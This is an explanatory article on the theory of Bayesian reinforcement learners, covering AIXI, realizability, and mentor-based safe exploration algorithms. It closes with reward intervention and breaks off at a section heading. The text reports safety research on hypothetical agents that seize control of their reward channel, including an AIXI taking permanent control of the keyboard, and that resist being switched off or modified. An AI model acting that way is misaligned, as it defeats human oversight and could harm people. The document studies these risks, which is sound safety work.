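# Safety Proposals from the Theory of Bayesian Reinforcement-Learning Agents

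## What a Bayesian reinforcement learner is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A Bayesian reinforcement learner is an idealised agent of this kind. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how its world works, updates them by Bayes' rule after each new observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AI safety theorists study it because they can prove things about it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the best-known such agent, AIXI, as a mathematical model of advanced AI. Most of these agents are unrealistic because they need unlimited computing power, but studying them can reveal dangers that remain even with perfect inference, which faster computers would not remove. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown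 Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, observe that getting an advanced agent to pursue its goals cautiously is hard even with unlimited computing power.

### The loop and its notation

An agent and an environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and network messages, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for a preset goal. Then the next step begins. Everything that happened before step $t$ is the history:

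$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1\, a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. For every possible history it gives the probability of each next action:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the other half of the loop. It gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action:

$$\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

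The true environment, written $\mu$ in the literature, has the same form. A world-model's predictions can depend on the whole history of interaction. For example, the thousandth reward may depend on the first action.

A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible future, and so the reward to expect. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so theorists discount: a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a world-model is the expected discounted reward from here on:

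$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the value, so that a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

The learner does not know $\mu$. It has a list $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, possibly an infinite list, and gives each of them a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero. To predict what comes next, it averages the models' predictions by their current weights. This average is the mixture $\xi$:

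$$\xi(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

Once the observation and reward arrive, let $p_\nu$ be the probability that model $\nu$ had assigned to them, and $p_\xi$ the probability under the mixture. Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones, the posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t+1}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \cdot \frac{p_\nu}{p_\xi}$$

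A model gains weight if it assigned the actual outcome a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. Both probabilities are conditional on the agent's action, so an agent that turns left learns about the world only from what it then sees, not from its choice to turn left.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi$$

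Because the mixture already contains every future update, this policy takes the value of information into account. An agent following it will use a few steps for an experiment if the result is expected to raise later reward by enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent stops exploring once it is certain enough.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent has only two world-models. At every step, model A assigns probability 0.9 to a reward of 1, and model B assigns it probability 0.5. The agent starts with a prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, so its mixture of the two gives the first reward a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. When the reward comes, the weight of A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.86, or about 0.942. Two more rewards would raise it further.

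| Rewards seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of a reward next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.860 |
| 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.877 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.887 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.893 |

After three rewards in a row, the probability of A is about 0.98. A miss at the fourth step would lower it to about 0.91, which is less than it was after one reward. A miss is five times as likely under B as under A, while a reward is only 1.8 times as likely under A as under B, so a miss is much stronger evidence than a reward.

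### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The 0.9 in that example came from nowhere. A learner meant for any world at all needs a principled starting point, and the usual choice rests on program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts, on some fixed universal computer $U$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A million zeros have a tiny complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since hardly any program does better than to quote them in full. A computable world-model is itself a program, one that calculates probabilities, so it has a complexity $K(\nu)$ too. Solomonoff's prior, which goes back to work by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, gives each model the weight

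$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a model that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Equivalently, the prior probability of a string is the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that string when its program is a sequence of coin flips. Leike traces this way of weighting models to Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

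Program length depends on the programming language. Translating a program from one language to another adds only an interpreter of fixed size. Genewein and colleagues report that theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, but add that it may matter in practice. The choice can matter a great deal for an agent that acts, as the dogmatic priors below show.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent with Solomonoff's prior over all computable worlds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ in one line, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting:

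$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the agent's actions, output exactly these observations and rewards, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums describe a plan in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over the environment's possible responses, chooses the best next action, and so on to the end.

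No computer can run AIXI. Leike proved that it is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice. Policies that fall short of AIXI by an arbitrarily small margin are limit computable, but still far from practical. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a cruder substitute that replaces the class of all programs with a mixture of Markov models, each of which uses only a limited number of past steps. Leike advises treating AIXI as a description of a very capable learner with the engineering left out, not as a plan for building one. Ebtekar and Cohen go further and see it as an idealisation of the simplicity bias of large neural networks.

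### A large world, partly hidden, with no second chances

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, a world in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the action. Proofs often also assume that the number of states is finite and that the world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys the field that drops these assumptions.

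Leike gives everyday reasons for dropping these assumptions. The real world is only partly observable, so a shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing from the kitchen. It is also too varied for a fixed list of states. Cohen and Hutter note that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, and that if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe in a state yesterday may not be safe there today. Recovery isn't always possible either, since a robot that drives off a cliff can't start again the way an Atari player can after losing a game. The assumption about recovery matters most for safety, because a theorem about an ergodic world excludes fatal accidents by its premises.

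An agent that assumes less about its environment needs more computation. Cohen and Hutter concede that with so few assumptions they cannot ensure that anyone could calculate the posterior in practice. Aslanides and colleagues ran into this problem with a small grid. A six-by-six grid with only two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion, and a computer that stored each as a separate world-model would run out of memory.

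### Realizability

One assumption stays. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, with some weight above zero:

$$\mu \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad w(\mu) > 0$$

Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a model that starts at zero stays there whatever happens. The earlier agent, which has only models A and B, might be in a world that gives three rewards and then no more, as described by a third model, C. If the agent had given C a prior of 0.001, taken from A's share, C would hold about 0.99 of the weight after ten misses. With a prior of zero on C, the agent instead becomes almost certain of B, the better of its two wrong models, and keeps expecting a reward every second step forever.

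The proofs rely mainly on the true model having a positive weight. The mixture is a sum that includes $w(\mu)\,\mu$, so the probability it gives to any sequence of events is at least $w(\mu)$ times the true one. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's total loss over the agent's whole life can exceed the true model's by at most $\log_2 (1/w(\mu))$ bits, which is ten bits for a starting weight of 1/1024. Because this limit is finite even if the agent runs forever, the errors must die away. The same quantity appears in later guarantees, such as Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on regret (the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy), which contains the term $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Cohen and Hutter's proofs use the related fact that, if the true model has positive weight, every other model either comes to agree with it about the future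 or has its weight go to zero.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that without realizability, a Bayesian still predicts almost as well as the best model on its list, but its posterior may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its beliefs about what causes what may be wrong. Every optimality result they know of for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, assumes realizability.

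Cohen and Hutter call the realizability assumption innocuous if the class of world-models is large enough, for instance if it includes every world-model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Leike likewise calls it rather weak. Demski and Garrabrant object that to represent such a class, an agent must be far bigger than the world it is learning about, whereas any real agent is a small part of its world. AIXI fails by this measure too, because it considers only computable worlds but is not computable itself, so no world it considers contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that reason about worlds containing agents like themselves. Realizability is therefore a much stronger assumption about the agent than about the world. This bears directly on safety, because questions about an agent's own off switch or reward channel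 concern a machine inside the world.

### Optimal by belief and optimal in fact

Even with realizability, a Bayes-optimal agent can do badly forever. Suppose an agent has two levers. The first follows either A or B from the example above, and the second gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The agent assigns A a probability of only 0.1 and has a discount factor of 0.5. A pull of the first lever then has an expected reward of 0.54. Even if one pull would reveal for certain which model is true, so that the agent could choose the better lever ever after, the plan "pull once, then choose" would be worth only 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.585, which is less than 0.6. So the agent, acting optimally by its own beliefs, never pulls the first lever. If A is true, it gives up 0.3 of expected reward at every step and never finds out, because the second lever yields no evidence about the first.

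According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable worlds, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular world. How much better depends on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly an agent can do by constructing a "dogmatic" prior, which gives high probability to worlds that punish any departure from some chosen policy with zero reward forever. Leike's lecture *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the policy of doing nothing as an example. An agent with that prior does nothing as long as it expects a little reward from doing so, and therefore never gathers the evidence that would show the punishment isn't real. It learns the true value of the policy it follows but nothing about the value of the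 policies it avoids.

A better prior would help in such a case, but no prior eliminates the gap. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter. It shows that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed in every computable world to come within less than a quarter of the best possible value and stay there. Agents that explore more can meet somewhat weaker standards of long-run optimality, but the exploration may itself be fatal in a world where mistakes can't be undone.

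Even a policy that is optimal in the true world is optimal only for the reward signal, which may poorly represent what the designers wanted. Ebtekar and Cohen compare a strict reward maximiser to a genie that grants wishes literally.

### Three dangers

A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover its lost reward. An agent that learns about bad states only by visiting them may fall into a trap before it has any sign of danger. Reward intervention means taking control of the process that delivers reward instead of doing the task the designers had in mind. Leike notes that this would be the most efficient way for an agent that can alter its own hardware and software to collect the maximum reward. An agent also has a reason to resist being switched off or modified, because it would usually earn less of the reward it now maximises. Designers therefore have to build in corrigibility,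 a disposition to let people correct the agent or shut it down.

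## Exploring safely with a mentor's help

An agent can't rely on trial and error in an environment with traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every time, while a single use of $b$ moves the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

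Most theorems about regret rely on setups where traps don't count against the agent. Some allow only worlds without traps, and others let the agent start afresh after every episode. Still others judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as perfect because nothing it could do would help. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees, if they cover a wide enough class of worlds, eventually enter every trap they come across. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for an agent that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, unless the simulation captures everything that matters about the real task.

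### Too little exploration

A Bayes-optimal agent won't necessarily enter every trap, because it may stop exploring altogether. The dogmatic prior, which keeps AIXI on some chosen policy $\pi$, is the extreme case, and the proof in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* is short. Start with any mixture $\xi$ over all computable worlds. Then build a world $\nu$ that produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and a reward of 0 forever after its first departure. Mix the two, with a small number $\varepsilon$:

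$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Their normalised weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. A departure from $\pi$ is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value in the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore stays with $\pi$ whenever the value of $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would keep to a policy worth 0.02 even if another policy were worth close to 1 under $\xi$ alone. Leike later adapted the proof to classes of worlds that don't contain the mixture itself by pairing each world with a variant that punishes departures from $\pi$ and giving the variant far more weight.

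Although no designer would pick this prior on purpose, the result rules out any guarantee for AIXI's actions that holds under every universal prior. For prediction, by contrast, changing the programming language adds only a constant number of errors. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, there is even a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so the agent's expected reward doesn't depend on what it does. *Bad Universal Priors* concedes that such a machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's whole lifetime.

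An agent with a fairly ordinary prior, like that of the agent with two levers, may also explore at first and stop later. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the uncertain action never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the beginning. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent explores.

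Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action never gives reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then returns to the safe action permanently, even if the uncertain one starts to give reward at step 101. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring, given how dangerous exploration can be.

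### Too much exploration

The obvious remedy is to demand that the agent eventually do as well as possible. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world $\nu$, the gap between its value and the best possible value from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. AIXI meets neither standard, but three other Bayesian agents meet at least one. Thompson sampling draws a world-model at random from the posterior, acts optimally for that model for a while, and then draws again. BayesExp explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Both are weakly optimal. Inq, which explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn,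 is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Their main assumption, "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true world has a value that approaches 1, which would mean almost maximal reward forever. The proof has two steps.

The first is to show that a strongly optimal agent tries every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out some plan in such a situation ten times and then never again. Another computable world matches the true one until the eleventh attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, but because it never makes the eleventh attempt, its experience is the same in both. Each time the situation recurs in the second world, the best policy is worth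 1, while by "No Heaven" the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, which contradicts its optimality. The agent must therefore make an eleventh attempt and, by the same argument, a twelfth and every later one. An induction extends the argument to plans of any length.

Suppose next that a situation keeps recurring in which some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent will keep trying this plan too. Its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Even at a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the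 real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could find no way to destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities recur at a steady rate.

The theorem doesn't give a time by which the disaster will happen, and "incapacitated" is a broad term that would also cover an agent whose engineers had blocked its access to every hazard. The "No Heaven" assumption limits the theorem less than it appears to, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not it holds. Designers could let an agent stop exploring by promising it near-maximal reward forever, but that would amount to freezing its policy.

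The theorem depends mainly on the requirement that the agent be optimal in every computable world. Such an agent must take seriously a world in which the next leap off a cliff leads to paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can leave such questions open, but its designers then need some other standard for it to meet.

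### Mentee: exploring only through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a mentor's performance as that standard. A mentor is a trusted human or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It defers to the mentor on some steps and watches what happens, and it takes the Bayes-optimal action on the rest. It keeps one posterior over world-models and another over the mentor's possible policies, and updates the second only when the mentor acts.

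Mentee decides when to defer by how much it expects to learn. It measures information by how far its posteriors would move (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it estimates the gain from handing over control for one step, two steps, and so on. Let $G_{m,k}$ be the information that the agent, $k$ steps ago, expected to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor. Mentee turns each estimate into a number between 0 and 1, $p_{m,k} = \min(1,\, \eta\, G_{m,k}/m)$, where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. Its probability of deferring, $\beta$, is a weighted average of these numbers:

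$$\beta = \sum_{m \geq 1} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \cdot \frac{p_{m,0} + p_{m,1} + \dots + p_{m,m-1}}{m}$$

Terms that refer to times before the agent's first step count as zero. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a proper probability. The average over $k$ includes recent estimates, so if $m$ steps of mentoring looked informative at the start, the agent has a good chance of deferring for all of them.

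Two results hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t}) \right] \geq 0$$

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, that the priors have finite entropy, and that the agent's effective planning horizon stays bounded. Finite entropy means there is only a finite amount to learn, so $\beta$ cannot keep returning above any fixed level, because the agent would then gain infinite information. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee accurately predicts the results of following the mentor. It also accurately predicts the results of its own policy, so it would switch if the mentor's were better.

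Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps, while the other learners explored until they fell into a trap. The test shows that an agent can outperform a weak mentor, at least when the mentor knows where all the traps are.

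Mentee's guarantee has a serious gap, because it still holds if Mentee enters a trap on one of its own steps. The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, and the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation might lead the agent to destruction while it pursues reward. Mentee defers when it would learn something from the mentor, not when its own next action looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's agent of the same year instead defers out of pessimism.

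### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy closes this gap for a much smaller class of worlds. The agent is compared with the best possible policy from the first step, so falling into a trap counts against it in full. There are finitely many states and actions, and $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world responds and how the mentor behaves. (Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor" and deferring to it "delegation".) Under every hypothesis the mentor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means that in every state it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$.

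The agent uses a cautious form of Thompson sampling. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and plans to follow the optimal policy for it. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. It defers to the mentor if, under any of them, the mentor would never take that action in that state. If the mentor would sometimes take it under all of them, the action must be safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. This holds even if the agent has never seen the mentor take it. To avoid deferring forever because of improbable hypotheses, the agent drops any whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$.

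Deferrals are limited for the same reason as in Mentee. The agent defers only when hypotheses with a substantial share of the probability disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor is informative. It starts with at most $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, and the expected number of deferrals is therefore of the order of $\ln N / (\eta \varepsilon)$. With the best choice of interval and threshold, the regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, satisfies

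$$\text{Regret} < C \left( N^6 \ln N \left( \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}| \right) (\bar{t} + 1) \right)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ reflects how much the agent loses from mistakes it can recover from. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead, regret goes to zero, while the number of deferrals grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$.

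The bound is numerically weak. A planning horizon of 10,000 steps means $1-\gamma = 0.0001$, which makes the last factor 0.1. But the bound also grows as $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. With the constant and all other factors set to 1, the bound would drop below the trivial value of 1 only for horizons beyond a trillion steps. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance. Kosoy's result matters mainly as a proof that such a bound exists in worlds with traps and without restarts.

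### Infinitely many states

A finite list of states is a large concession for an agent in the real world. With finitely many states, Plaut and colleagues object, an agent with enough time can simply ask about each of them. Their own algorithm allows infinitely many, described by $n$ numbers each, and replaces the list with an assumption called local generalization. If $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $P(s, a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$, then for any two states $s$ and $s'$

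$$\left\| P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \right\|_{TV} \leq L \, \| s - s' \|$$

The left side measures how much the outcome changes if the agent, in state $s$, uses what the mentor did in $s'$. The change can be at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption might fail when spots are described only by size, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that, without such an assumption, an agent can't avoid catastrophe even when the set of possible mentor policies is simple.

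The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals the right answer after every step. Many algorithms do this well. To save the mentor's time, the agent asks for the answer on only a random sample of about $k$ out of $T$ steps and trains the predictor on those. The number of wrong predictions then grows by a factor of up to about $T/k$.

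Wrong predictions can be fatal, so the next reduction adds a check for unfamiliar states. Before taking the predicted action, the agent looks for an earlier state, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is none, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, a wrong prediction that passes the check adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers this bound but makes the agent ask for help more often. With the right choice of $\varepsilon$ and $k$, the total added risk over all $T$ steps falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so a longer run adds less risk in total as well as per step.

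The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns reward. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and loss from taking worse actions in the states it does reach. An agent whose total added risk is small can't drift far from the mentor's states, so both losses are small. Total regret over $T$ steps is at most about $T$ times the total added risk.

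Regret and the number of questions thus both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is slower than $T$, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question go to zero. Unlike in Mentee's theorem, the mentor and the agent each run separately from the same starting state, so if the mentor would have reached heaven and the agent is in hell, the agent's regret is nearly $T$.

The number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, but how much more slowly depends heavily on $n$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the formula gives questions on about 3% of steps if one number describes a state, and on about 53% if ten numbers do. The bound on questions also grows with the size of the region the agent visits. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to perfect detection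 of unfamiliar inputs, an unsolved problem. It also never uses the reward signal, only the mentor's answers, so it can't search for a better policy than the mentor's.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe option. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on one known input, and its reward changes at a rate of at most $L$ as inputs move away from that one. The agent's choices don't affect later inputs, so there are no trap states, and a catastrophe is a single enormous loss.

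Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Committing might always give a payoff of 1, or it might always give $1 - LT$, and the agent can find out which only by committing. With $L = 1$ and a thousand rounds, committing once in the bad case adds 999 to the agent's regret, while never committing in the good case leads to a regret of 1,000. No algorithm can make its regret grow more slowly than linearly in both cases, which is another form of the Heaven or Hell problem.

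Their algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ (about 14 for a million rounds) around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. The algorithm divides the ball into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence there shows, with high confidence, that committing does harm. So the agent learns by making mistakes, but only where the assumption on $L$ limits how bad they can be. If the inputs come independently from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than $T$, but only slightly more slowly if the distribution often produces extreme inputs or if inputs have many dimensions.

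All of this depends on the agent being able to abstain. Software that flags suspicious X-rays can leave a case to the doctors, but an autopilot can't just stop flying the plane. For an agent like that, doing nothing is another action that might lead to disaster.

### Who could be the mentor

The agents make different demands on the mentor. They also differ in whether they are Bayesian.

| Agent | Bayesian? | What protects it from traps | What it needs from the mentor |
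|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Yes, with posteriors over worlds and mentor policies | The mentor does all the exploring | A policy among the agent's hypotheses, and trust that the mentor explores safely |
| Delegative learner | Yes, it samples from a posterior | It takes only actions that the mentor might take | No fatal action in any state, and sometimes an optimal one |
| Help-seeking algorithm of 2025 | No | It asks in unfamiliar states | A policy from a known class, with similar actions suitable in similar states |
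| Abstaining algorithm of 2026 | No | It abstains far from familiar inputs | No mentor |

The 2025 algorithm is close to Bayesian. One version keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have and lowers a policy's weight when it predicts wrongly, much as Bayes' rule would. But it assigns no probabilities to hypotheses about how the world works. Plaut and colleagues count this as an advantage, since computing a posterior over worlds is intractable without strong assumptions such as Kosoy's finite list. The 2026 algorithm uses averages and confidence limits.

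All three agents with a mentor require less of the human than a common alternative, in which an overseer watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. The overseer has to recognise every dangerous action, including ones that no human would have thought of, while a mentor only has to act. For example, a pilot may not know that some strange sequence of control settings would bring the aircraft down, yet still be a safe mentor because he or she would never fly that way. Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better if people can recognise the risks, since it leaves a successful agent alone the rest of the time, but they doubt that people can do so in complex environments.

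Requiring the mentor to avoid traps is still demanding when the agent has chosen some of the actions. A surgeon who has never lost a patient through carelessness may be much less reliable when taking over halfway through an operation that a machine has conducted in an unfamiliar way. Kosoy's condition covers this case only by assuming that the mentor is safe in every state, including states the mentor would never have brought about. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm handles the case better, because it is guaranteed to keep the agent close to the states the mentor would have reached. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor sometimes makes fatal mistakes, the agent will make them nearly as often.

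Relying on what a mentor would do also limits what the agent can achieve. Kosoy's agent can match the best possible policy only because the mentor is assumed to take an optimal action now and then in every state. If no human would make the best move, this assumption fails, and the agent may never be allowed to try that move on its own. Mentee may try it, but its theorems don't guarantee that it will avoid traps. A design that is safe because it stays within human habits therefore misses some of the discoveries that might have made a very capable agent worth building.

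Mentors also have limited time, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system could have a human supervisor as such systems multiply. The proofs that deferral becomes rare in the long run partly ease this concern, but the agent asks most of its questions early, when it knows least, and a driver or surgeon may have only seconds to answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at how people raise children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is not, and the child can then explore alone without a parent choosing each action. Doing the same for an artificial agent would save the mentor's time, but whoever arranged the surroundings would have to know in advance which dangers to remove.

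## Agents that interfere with their reward, and a boxed design that removes the motive

A mentor can keep an agent out of traps, but the agent still maximises reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes how this could lead AIXI to take control of its own reward. Suppose an operator gives AIXI its reward by pressing keys on a computer. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key is pressed on that computer. Since this is true, it will probably end up with most of the posterior weight. If some plan would then give AIXI permanent control of the keyboard, with nobody left who could take it back, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out, because doing the intended work would yield less reward.

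Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to advanced reinforcement learners in general in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They conclude that if six assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably take control of the process that delivers its reward, with catastrophic results for people. Cohen goes through the assumptions one at a time in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

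### Two explanations of the same rewards

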